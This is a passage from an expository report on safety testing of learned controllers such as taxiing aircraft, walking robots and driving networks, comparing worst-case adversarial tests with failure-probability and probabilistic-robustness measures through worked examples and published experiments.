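# Testing learned controllers by how likely their failures are, not only by their worst case

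## Controllers, inputs and three questions about failure

A learned controller is a trained model that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers have built such controllers, usually as neural networks, to steer cars, taxi aircraft and fly quadrotors. They have to test these controllers because a network learns its rules in training, and inspecting it doesn't readily show what the vehicle will do in an untried situation. Road trials can be dangerous early in a design's development, and mathematical proof becomes intractable for large networks, so much of the testing takes place in simulators, where testers can change the weather, the sensors and the surrounding traffic.

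A tester with a simulator can search for any input that makes the controller fail, or ask which failing inputs the controller is likely to encounter in use and how often. These questions have different answers, and both depend on a few definitions.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as an image from a vehicle's camera, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. The action moves the vehicle, and its new position changes the next observation. A controller's error therefore affects the situation it has to handle next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next photograph.

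Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, studied a small example: a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second, guided by one image per second from a camera on its wing. From each image a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and the angle between its heading and that line, θ. A fixed formula then converts the two estimates into a steering command. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, wrote out a version of the loop for the same aircraft:

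- steering angle: φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ
- new position: p + vΔt sin θ
- new heading: θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres. The units are metres for p and degrees for angles, and the time step is one second. If the aircraft rolls parallel to the centre line but 2 metres to one side, and the network estimates this correctly, the formula gives a steering angle of 1.48 degrees back towards the line. Over the next second the heading turns by about the same amount, and in the second after that the aircraft moves 13 centimetres closer to the line. By then new images have arrived and the steering has changed again.

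The same equations show how a loop corrects small errors. If the aircraft is exactly on the line and the network misestimates its position by half a metre in a single image, the aircraft drifts about 6 centimetres to one side before the later, correct estimates bring it back. If the network makes the same error in every image, the aircraft settles half a metre off the line. Neither error matters much if failure means straying more than 10 metres from the line, as it does in the tests by Julian and colleagues. In their 400 runs with unaltered images, the aircraft started up to 5 metres off the line and was within about a metre of it after 20 seconds every time.

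Julian and colleagues next tested errors that keep pushing the aircraft in a harmful direction. They changed each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched for sequences of altered images that would drive the aircraft off the taxiway. With changes of up to 0.027 the search found no failure, but it could have missed one, so 0.027 is not a guaranteed safe limit. At 0.028 it found a failure that took 26 steps, and at 0.040 it found one that took 11. A check on single images can bound how far one altered image moves the steering, but engineers cannot use it to find where in a run such movements add up to an accident.

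Errors can also grow without a tester's help. Many controllers learn by imitating an expert, a method known to suffer from *compounding errors*. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, a small error moves the robot into a situation that the expert's demonstrations rarely covered, where the controller does worse, and the next error takes it further away. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, a simple imitating controller's error during a run exceeds its error on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system, left alone, damps out disturbances. In a simulation of one such system, random actions eventually did better than every learned controller, because the errors they caused did not accumulate.

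That result concerns hard cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also identified ways to avoid the problem, such as demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. Still, a low error rate on recorded data is weak evidence of how a controller will behave in closed loop, so tests should cover the whole run.

### Disturbances, failures and the input model

What happens in a run depends on the controller and on everything around it. A *disturbance* is anything the tester varies that the controller does not choose. Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. The notation here follows Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of methods for testing software that controls physical machines. One run has a sequence of disturbances

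x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

with one entry for each time step. If the controller, the simulator and the starting point stay fixed, x settles everything that happens, so the run is a function of the disturbances, f(x).

A *failure* is a run that breaks a stated safety requirement, which must be precise enough for a computer to check. For two aircraft, Corso and colleagues give the rule that horizontal separation must never fall below 500 feet while vertical separation is below 100 feet. Because a rule like this forbids a bad event, a single recorded run is enough to show that a system has broken it. The *failure set*, F, contains every disturbance sequence x for which the run f(x) breaks the requirement.

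The *input model* is a probability distribution over disturbances, with density p(x). It should describe the disturbances the system will meet in deployment. Engineers build it from expert knowledge or data. If the disturbances at different time steps are independent, the density of a sequence is the product p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(xₙ). A failure that requires twenty slightly unusual sensor readings in a row may therefore be less likely than one that requires a single very unusual reading.

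When disturbances vary continuously, p is a density, and any one exact sequence has probability zero. Probabilities come from integrating p over a region of sequences. The failure set F depends on the controller, so retraining can change it. The density p comes from the input model, which describes the surroundings, so two controllers for the same truck on the same roads may share one p but have quite different failure sets.

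### Input violations and the operational design domain

A controller's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE and mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day. A typical case, from another vocabulary's entry for the term, is a system built to drive only on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather.

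Aviation also uses ODDs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) specifies one for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The runway must have its distinctive markings and be fully visible, the images must be taken in clear daylight, and the aircraft must be inside an approach cone that extends 3 nautical miles from the runway.

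An *input violation* is an input outside the range for which engineers designed, trained or verified the controller. These ranges can differ. When Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 training images with their operational design domain (ODD), only 7,868 fell inside it. Conversely, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the driving domain but appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it. Anyone who reports an input violation should say which range the input falls outside.

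An input violation may or may not lead to a failure, and a failure may or may not begin with an input violation. For a self-driving truck that its designers intended for motorways in clear weather, all four combinations are possible:

| | The run stays safe | The run ends in failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Input within the range** | On a clear day a car ahead brakes normally, and the truck slows in time. | On a clear day the truck underestimates the speed of a merging car and hits it. |
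| **Input violation** | Fog exceeds the design limit, but the camera still picks up the lane markings and the truck keeps its lane. | Snow hides the lane markings, and the truck drifts into a car in the next lane. |

The off-diagonal cells, a collision on a clear day and a safe passage through fog, are not rare, and the runway experiment allows a rough count. Dario and colleagues ran their network on 2,212 test images and used the approach cone alone to decide which ones were outside the ODD. Under a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway, the network erred on about 20% of all images, and roughly three-quarters of those errors were on images inside the cone. Their figures imply error rates of about 20% inside the cone and 22% outside it. In this experiment, knowing that an input was outside the approach cone was almost no help in predicting whether the network would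 get it wrong.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers. When they doubled the brightness of a set of test images, accuracy fell only from 94% to 80%. They then simulated a perfect alarm that flags every image from outside the training distribution and no others. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, so that any answer had to be wrong, the alarm missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the experiments, because the network also misclassified some images from within the training distribution.

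These experiments count wrong outputs on single images, but a wrong output alone is not a failure in the sense used here. A badly outlined runway in one frame may do no harm if the outline in the next frame is right. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should judge unfamiliar inputs by how they affect the whole robot's competence.

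The ODD and the input model are also easy to confuse. The ODD defines the conditions a controller is designed for, while the input model describes how often conditions occur both inside and outside the ODD. A truck designed for fair weather will sometimes meet rain before it can pull over. If the input model covers only conditions inside the ODD, it assigns that rain a probability of zero, and any failure probability calculated from it holds only while the truck remains inside the ODD.

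### Three tasks for a tester

Corso and colleagues divide safety testing into three tasks. The simplest to state is *falsification*, which means finding any x in F. It does not use the input model, so a bizarre failure counts as much as a plausible one. Engineers use falsification to discover unknown failure modes and fix them in the next version. If the search finds no failures, confidence in the system grows with the amount of searching. Proving that F is empty requires formal verification, which covers every permitted disturbance but has difficulty with large systems.

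*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x in F with the highest density p(x), which this report calls the likeliest failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* presents a method for this task and explains that it is needed because, in applications such as autonomous driving, the surroundings are too unpredictable for engineers to eliminate failures completely. For example, a pedestrian can always step out too late for any vehicle to stop. Since some failure always exists, finding one is not very informative. Developers want to know which failures to expect first so that they can decide what to fix.

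*Failure probability estimation* asks how much probability F contains in total:

P(F) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x in F.

A regulator or a company's safety board can compare the estimated failure probability with an acceptable limit, which is why *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes the estimate as an important step in certification. Its single method serves all three tasks, which share many techniques, but their answers are not interchangeable. An engineer who wants to know what went wrong needs more than a failure probability, and a regulator cannot work out how often accidents will happen from the probability density of the most likely failure.

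### Controllers A and B

Two invented controllers make the difference concrete. Each run has a single time step and two disturbances: an error e₁ in the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, and an error e₂ in its measured speed. Each error is in units of its own standard deviation. The errors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input model is therefore

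p(e₁, e₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(e₁² + e₂²)/2).

The density is highest at (0, 0), where both sensors are exactly right, and falls at the same rate in every direction, so the likelihood of a pair of errors depends only on its distance from that point.

Controller A fails whenever e₁ exceeds 4, whatever the value of e₂. Controller B fails only inside a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (3, 0), and it handles every other pair of errors safely, including much larger ones. B can therefore fail at smaller sensor errors than A, but A's failure set is unbounded. Which controller is safer?

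## What a worst-case test shows and what it leaves out

A worst-case test ranks controllers by the smallest disturbance that can make them fail, and by that measure A is safer than B. The tester chooses a set of allowed disturbances, usually everything up to some size ε. A controller has *worst-case robustness* over the set if no disturbance in it makes the controller fail. A single disturbance that causes a failure rules this out, however unlikely it is and however many safe disturbances surround it.

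For A and B, the obvious set is a disc of radius ε around (0, 0). A's nearest failures are 4 away from that point. B's nearest failures are on the edge of its small disc, at a distance of 3 − 0.01 = 2.99. If the tester sets ε at 3.5, A passes and B fails.

For networks that take images as input, testers usually limit the change to each pixel instead. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) call a network robust on an image if no change within the limit can alter its classification. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images on which the network is both correct and robust. Their largest limit was 8 steps on a 256-step colour scale, a change that people tend to overlook or take for noise.

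### How a gradient attack works

The failure sets of A and B are simple enough to draw on paper. Nobody can draw the failure set of a network that reads thousands of pixels, and deciding whether it contains a point within ε is NP-hard, so testers cannot compute the answer in reasonable time for networks of the usual size. In most tests they therefore run an *attack*, which is a search for one failing point. A gradient attack on an image works as follows:

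1. The tester picks an ordinary image and a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. For a steering network, the loss could be the gap between the chosen angle and the correct one.
2. A computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a slight brightening would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
3. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
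4. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, the attack sets it back to the limit.
5. The attack recalculates the gradient at the new image and repeats the process until the output is wrong enough to count or the steps run out.

The simplest version, the *fast gradient sign method*, takes one step of full size. If x is the image and L is the loss, it adds

μ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x),

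which moves each pixel up or down by ε. An iterative version takes k steps of size ε/k, so it can correct its direction along the way.

A successful attack proves that a failure lies within ε, but an unsuccessful one is only weak evidence that none does. For example, if controller B's loss is flat everywhere outside its tiny disc, the gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. A tester could easily miss the disc and pass both controllers at ε = 3.5.

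A controller in a loop is harder to attack, because testers have to find a whole sequence of disturbances and often can't calculate a gradient through the simulator. They can instead train a second network as the attacker using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. At each time step, the attacker observes the robot's state and picks the next disturbance, and its reward depends on making the robot fail.

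### A failing point that nothing selects

One objection to worst-case tests is that they overstate risk. In traffic, B fails only if the distance error is between 2.99 and 3.01 while the speed error is within 0.01 of zero. Sensor noise has no tendency to produce that pair of errors, although an attacker would search for it.

With images, the gap between an attack and ordinary noise is far larger. Suppose a network's steering output is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel can change by up to 0.01. An attack that moves every pixel by the full amount in the harmful direction shifts the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If noise instead moves each pixel by the same amount, but independently up or down with equal probability, most of the changes cancel and the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The noise would match the attack only if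 all 10,000 changes happened to be in the harmful direction.

The calculation treats the network as a weighted sum, which is often roughly how real networks behave over small changes in input. It also assumes that pixels vary independently, which is reasonable for electronic noise but not for glare or a dirty lens. At least for independent noise, a nearby failing point is a poor guide to how often the controller will fail. Removing that point would still be worthwhile if doing so had no downsides, but experiments on robots suggest that the downsides can be large.

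### Training robots against the worst case

The usual way to remove nearby failing points is *adversarial training*. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to minimise its average loss on n recorded examples. Adversarial training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + μ), yᵢ),

where the maximum runs over all changes μ up to size ε. Here f_θ(xᵢ + μ) is the network's output on the altered input and yᵢ is the correct answer. A fast gradient attack usually supplies an approximate maximum.

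In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tried this on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognised the gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another converted 541 distance readings from a laser scanner into one of seven movements. The researchers trained several versions of each network and tested each version in seven scenarios, including a narrow hallway and a person standing against direct sunlight.

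Adversarial training made the gesture network less accurate on ordinary images. Accuracy was 98.4% without it, 92.8% when training changed pixels by up to 1 step, and 71.9% with changes of up to 2 steps. The robot misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively. Training with 1-step changes therefore did no visible harm on the robot, but training with 2-step changes, which people still can't see, made it unreliable.

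For the scanner network, the researchers used a stricter method, which guarantees that the network will not drive forward when certain readings show an object within 20 centimetres. A network with ordinary training completed all seven scenarios, while networks trained to three increasingly strict versions of the rule completed five, four and none. The ordinary network completed the most scenarios but was also the only one open to attack. The researchers found scanner readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. They tested only one robot in these few scenarios, so the exact counts matter less than the steady decline as the rule became stricter.

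A year later, Lechner and colleagues asked whether larger networks and newer training methods had closed the gap. They tested 456 models on three tasks, including steering a car in a simulator using camera images. In 200 drives in summer and winter, the seasons in the training data, most networks with ordinary training never left the road. At the larger attack limits, no adversarially trained network could drive safely.

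Their results for gestures were more mixed. A network with ordinary training had the best accuracy on newly collected images, 94.1%, but its robust accuracy was below 1%. The largest network, with 304 million weights, did better when the researchers perturbed both the images and the weights during training. It reached 88.9% on new images and 89.7% under attack, compared with 85.9% and 20.8% after ordinary training. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so the gain on new images may be chance, but the added robustness did not obviously reduce accuracy in this case. In the third task, scanner navigation, no network with a safety guarantee reached 80% accuracy, which earlier trials had suggested the robot needed. Across the tasks, the team judged that adversarial training still reduced accuracy by about ten times as much as the newer methods restored.

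A later experiment on a four-legged robot, reported in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had a better outcome. The robot's controller had already been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground environments. The researchers trained an attacker that could send the robot velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify its estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. They then continued training the controller, with a 5% chance that it would face this attacker instead of random disturbances. New attackers failed to topple the retrained robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Retraining changed the robot's average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains.

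No controlled comparison explains why the walking robot kept its performance. Using few attacks in training may have helped, since Shi and colleagues warn that too many make a robot over-cautious. The kind of disturbance may matter too, because a controller can learn a useful response to a shove but learns nothing about the road from invisible pixel changes. In some cases, greater robustness still comes with worse performance when there is no attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, compared six robust training methods, and on a simulated one-legged hopper the method that held up best under attack also earned the lowest reward without one.

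### Dangers outside the allowed set

Worst-case tests can also miss risk, because they cover only the set of disturbances the tester chose. Choosing the set already involves a crude judgement about likelihood, since the test gives full weight to every disturbance in the set and ignores the rest. Shi and colleagues, for instance, ruled out a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot as unrealistic. With images, a limit on the change to each pixel can exclude common events while including countless patterns of faint noise that no camera will ever record. If sunlight doubles the brightness of a pixel from 100 to 200, for example, the change is more than twelve times a limit of 8 steps.

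In the driving experiment by Lechner and colleagues, robustness to small changes did not carry over to the large ones that any car will encounter within a year. Besides the drives in summer and winter, they ran 200 drives per network and attack limit in autumn and at night, conditions absent from the training data. No adversarially trained network could cope with these conditions, and adversarial training made the driving considerably worse, especially in autumn. Across all four conditions, the networks with ordinary training drove best.

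An unusual layout can also cause a failure, without any noise or bad light. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that find their way through computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. On average the agents did as well as people. Without altering the images directly, the researchers searched for maze layouts that defeated an agent. They found some in which it never reached the goal, and several of these were surprisingly simple. The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with very different network architectures.

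Moving a wall changes much of what an agent sees, so a test of small pixel changes would never have included these mazes, and a good average score had hidden them. The failures transferred between agents, so their cause probably lies partly in something the agents share, such as their training mazes, and swapping one network for another may not remove it. The objection that nothing selects the failing point is also weaker here, because a person laying out a building could easily arrive at a simple floor plan, though the experiment does not show how often that would happen. This is still a worst-case search, but the set it covers includes situations people might create.

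### When the attack is too weak

Even within the allowed set, a tester learns only about the failures the attack finds. Shi and colleagues showed this on a simpler walking controller. They pushed the robot at random in four ways: with a constant force, with a force that changed every two seconds, with the maximum force in random directions, and with brief impacts. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials, but a trained attacker with the same force limit made it fall every time.

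Zero falls in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and only for the kind of pushes tested. People did little better than the random trials at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds a joystick and five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, and three succeeded.

Attackers that learn can also be too weak. Against the controller from the underground contest, an attacker that could use only false commands, only false orientation readings or only pushes never caused a fall, but an attacker that could use any two of these did. An attacker can also be weak because of its reward. A common method gives it the negative of the controller's reward, but that reward covered details such as speed and effort, and a fall scored zero. Shi and colleagues found that an attacker trained this way made the robot walk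 badly without knocking it over, because prolonged bad walking gave it more reward than a fall. A tester who had tried only one of these weaker attackers would have had no sign that the controller could fail.

The failures they found are more plausible than those caused by invisible pixel patterns. The attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot when orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees, but succeeded in both when the limit was 3 degrees. On flat indoor ground, the robot's ordinary estimation errors peaked at almost 3 degrees. The first attackers flipped the errors abruptly between extremes, so the researchers added a penalty that made the sequences smoother and more like real data. They concluded that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible". Their measurements support this conclusion as far as the size of the errors is concerned, but the attacker also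 chose the errors' order and timing, and nobody estimated how often ordinary errors would follow such a pattern.

The result of a worst-case test also depends on the settings used to train the attacker, such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against simulated robots protected by six different defences. The strongest 5% of combinations, about 22 for each defence, overlapped very little between defences, so settings that produce a dangerous attacker against one agent may produce a harmless one against another. A developer who reuses settings from earlier work can therefore make a new controller look robust because the attack is weak. To guard against this, Andam and colleagues tried 2,328 attackers on each agent, where earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200. Evaluating six agents in a single environment took about 8,300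 hours of processor time.

With that many attackers, the developer has to decide how to combine the results. Andam and colleagues give an example where the mean and the median both favour an agent that does very badly against some attackers. They prefer to average the agent's results against the most damaging few per cent of attackers, and add that outside safety-critical uses, judging an agent by its single worst result can be "overly conservative". This average is still not a failure probability, because the percentage is a share of a list of attackers that the researchers drew up, and that list has no connection with how often anything happens in deployment.

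### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The claim that nothing selects the failing point assumes that the disturbances come from weather, wear and other people's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't hold when someone is trying to make the controller fail. An opponent who knows about B's disc and can set both sensor errors precisely will choose (3, 0) every time, even though that input almost never occurs otherwise. The input model p(x) then no longer describes the inputs the controller receives, so a low failure probability calculated from it doesn't show that the controller is safe against that opponent.

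Distance is then the right thing to measure. If the opponent can shift the sensor readings by at most 3.5 standard deviations, it can make B fail whenever it likes but can never make A fail. If the limit is 5, it can make either controller fail whenever it likes. The worst-case ranking of the two controllers is correct for an opponent whose limit is between 2.99 and 4 standard deviations, even though it is a poor guide to how they handle sensor noise.

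An opponent may be able to defeat a controller without interfering with its sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes attacks in simulated two-player contests between robots, including one where a runner tries to cross a line and the other player tries to stop it. The attackers could affect their victims' observations only by moving their own bodies. They trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victims had, and they reliably won with movements that looked random. Their joints allowed these positions, but observing them disrupted the activity inside the victims' networks.

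AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that the same victims performed well against normal opponents and opponents that moved at random, so they would have passed an evaluation based on either group. A human tester would also have struggled to find the weakness, because the successful attackers did not look like difficult opponents. In these simulated games, an attacker could practise against its victim as often as it needed to. A manufacturer that installs one fixed controller in thousands of vehicles may give a determined attacker a similar opportunity.

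Retraining a controller against the attacker that beat it may protect it only against that attacker. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with their simpler walking controller. They first limited the attacker to sideways pushes in one direction, and it learned to topple the robot. They then retrained the controller against those pushes and let a new attacker push from either side. The new attacker also toppled the robot, mostly with pushes from the side that the retraining had left out.

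AIhub therefore recommends repeating the cycle of attack and retraining, or training against a population of different opponents. Repeating the cycle doesn't guarantee that the attacks will run out. When researchers alternated attack and defence several times in the game with the runner, the attackers developed new tricks, such as lying on their backs or doing the splits. In the underground contest, however, Shi and colleagues could not train a new attacker to beat the controller after they had retrained it. But attacker settings that work against one agent often fail against another, so a developer has to tune new attackers against the retrained controller before concluding that none can beat it.

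## Measuring how much of an input range fails

When no opponent chooses the inputs, a tester can ask what share of them fails instead of how close the nearest failure is. *Probabilistic robustness* (PR) is the probability that a model stays correct when perturbations are drawn at random from a stated distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods for image classifiers, define it for one image x with correct label y:

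PR(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from Pr(· | x).

Here f(x + δ) is the class the network assigns to the altered image, and Pr(· | x) is a distribution of perturbations δ up to size γ. If a network correctly classifies 970 of 1,000 randomly altered copies of an image, its estimated PR on that image is 97%, but it would fail a worst-case test on the same image.

For a controller, staying correct means completing a run without breaking the safety requirement. If the disturbances follow the input model, PR is 1 − P(F), where P(F) is the failure probability.

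### Around one input or over all of them

The formula gives the PR around a single image. PRBench summarizes a whole network by its average PR over the test images and by the share of test images whose PR reaches a chosen threshold, such as 99%.

Two networks can score the same on one summary and very differently on the other. Suppose one network correctly classifies 99% of the altered copies of every image in a set of 100. Another correctly classifies every altered copy of 99 images and misclassifies every altered copy of the last. Both have an average PR of 99%, but with a threshold of 99.5%, the first network scores 0% and the second scores 99%. The second network's developers have only one image to investigate, while the first network's errors are spread over the whole set.

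An average over a test set also gives every image the same weight, whereas a failure probability weights each situation by how often it occurs. If a truck makes 90% of its trips on motorways, where it fails once in a million trips, and 10% in towns, where it fails once in a thousand, its overall failure probability is about 1 in 10,000 per trip. A test set with equal numbers of motorway and town trips would give 5 in 10,000, even if the failure rates it measured on motorways and in towns were both correct.

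### Controllers A and B under four distributions

Controller A fails whenever the distance error e₁ exceeds 4. Under the normal input model, the probability of that is 3.2 in 100,000. Controller B fails inside a disc of radius 0.01 around (3, 0). The density hardly changes across so small a disc, so B's failure probability is close to the disc's area times the density at its centre:

π × 0.01² × (1/2π) exp(−4.5) = 5.6 in 10 million.

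A therefore fails about 57 times as often as B, even though B failed the worst-case test at ε = 3.5 and A passed it.

Other distributions give very different numbers. If the pair of errors is equally likely to fall anywhere on a disc of radius 5 around (0, 0), A's failures cover 4.09 of the disc's 78.5 units of area, or 5.2%. B's share is (0.01/5)², or 0.0004%.

| Distribution of the two errors | A's failure probability | B's failure probability |
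|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Uniform on a disc of radius 5 | 5.2 × 10⁻² | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Uniform on a disc of radius 3.5 | 0 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹² |

A's failure probability rises from 0.003% to 5.2% between the first two rows, although the controller is the same. Half the draws from the larger disc lie more than 3.5 units from the centre, compared with only 0.2% of draws from the normal distribution. A figure such as "99.99% robust" in a test report therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution the inputs were drawn from.

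The ranking reverses in the last two rows, where the sensors are half as noisy. Both controllers almost never fail, but B fails about 5,000 times as often as A. As the noise shrinks, large errors become rare so quickly that the nearest failure accounts for most of the total failure probability, and the ranking by probability comes to match the worst-case ranking.

Choosing a distribution also means choosing which kinds of change count as perturbations. In *PRoA*, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) point out that a camera vibrates on a bumpy road, which rotates and blurs its images, while most verification methods consider only small changes to each pixel. Their method samples random rotations, blurs or colour shifts until it can decide, with a stated level of confidence, whether a network's error rate is below a tolerated limit. They compare tolerating some errors to accepting that a wireless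 network will occasionally lose a message. The tester still has to decide which rotation angles to allow and how often each occurs. If the distribution is unknown, the tester can use a range of plausible ones.

### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

The failure rate under random noise and the distance to the nearest failure measure different things, but for some failure sets each determines the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out this connection for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

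Take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values. Suppose the errors form a *half-space*, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, at a distance d from x₀. Controller A's failure set is a half-space in two dimensions. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference.
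2. The noise in any one direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixel values there are. The error rate μ is therefore the probability that such a variable exceeds d, which is Φ(−d/σ). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.
3. Solving for d gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

For A, σ is 1 and μ is 3.2 in 100,000, and the formula returns the correct distance of 4. In an image example from Ford and colleagues, σ is 0.1 and the network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

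In this example, a typical noisy copy is more than 20 times as far from the original as the nearest error is. Each of the n pixel values adds about σ² to the squared length of the noise, so a typical copy lies about σ√n from the original. The small images here have 3,072 values (three colours for each of 32 × 32 pixels), so that distance is 5.54. With only three values, it would be about 0.17, and a typical copy would be closer to the original than the nearest error.

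So a high-dimensional classifier can have errors very close to ordinary images even if its failure set is not oddly shaped. Very little of the noise points in the harmful direction, as in the earlier example of a steering output that sums 10,000 pixels.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the formula, with its nearest errors further away than predicted.

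The formula is less reliable for an individual image. For a photograph of a panda, it gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest point that the network would label "miniature poodle", but a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error much closer, at 0.024.

The formula can be badly wrong for failure sets of other shapes. Given controller B's failure probability, it puts the nearest failure at a distance of 4.87, but the true distance is 2.99. A related result holds for a failure set of any shape, provided its error rate μ under normal noise is below one half. At least half of the noisy samples then lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the image example, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. This guarantee applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original image.

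Where the half-space is a fair approximation, defending against attacks and reducing errors in noise are largely the same task. If training doubled the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would fall from 1% to less than 2 in a million. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved both kinds of robustness, but each improved the one it targeted more. They also showed that testing with random noise can expose defences that flatten the gradient so that attacks fail, but leave the errors where they were.

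### Between the average and the worst case

Measures that fall between the average and the worst result are useful when failures differ in severity. Let L be a loss that is larger for worse outcomes, such as the speed at which a vehicle hits an obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 runs with random disturbances, the vehicle avoids a collision in 990, hits an obstacle at 5 metres per second in nine, and hits one at 20 metres per second in the remaining run.

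| Measure | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.065 |
| 99% quantile | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 6.5 |
| Norm with q = 2 | 0.79 |
| Norm with q = 10 | 10.0 |
| Worst run | 20 |

The 99% *quantile* is the lowest value that the loss does not exceed in at least 99% of runs. It is easy to explain to a safety board, but it does not depend on how large the losses above it are. It would still be 0 if all ten collisions had happened at 40 metres per second.

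The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst share ρ of runs, here the worst 1%. It equals the smallest value, over all choices of α, of

α + E[max(L − α, 0)]/ρ,

where E is the average over the disturbances. In the example, α = 0 gives 0.065/0.01 = 6.5. A training algorithm can estimate this expression from random samples and reduce it by gradient steps, without knowing in advance where the worst 1% begins.

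Rice and colleagues proposed a family of norms in 2021 that moves smoothly from one extreme to the other. Each norm is

(E[L^q])^(1/q).

When q = 1, the norm is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and the norm approaches the maximum. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey and colleagues object that the norm is hard to calculate during training and that q has no clear relationship to the robustness of the trained network. An engineer can explain why the worst 1% of runs matters, but would struggle to justify choosing q = 10 over q = 12.

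If L records only whether a run failed (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), these measures add nothing to a ranking of controllers by failure probability. The CVaR is then P(F)/ρ, up to a maximum of 1, and the norm is P(F)^(1/q). The quantile is 0 if P(F) is at most ρ, and 1 otherwise. None of them decreases as P(F) increases, so none can reverse the order of two controllers. To learn more from these measures, a tester has to record how bad each failure was, or apply them across situations to see how the controller does in the worst 1%.

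### What training does to both measures

Worst-case training has a poor record on the driving and wheeled robots described earlier, but training against random perturbations may not work any better. The evidence comes from PRBench, the largest comparison, which covers 229 trained image classifiers across seven datasets and ten network architectures but does not include controllers.

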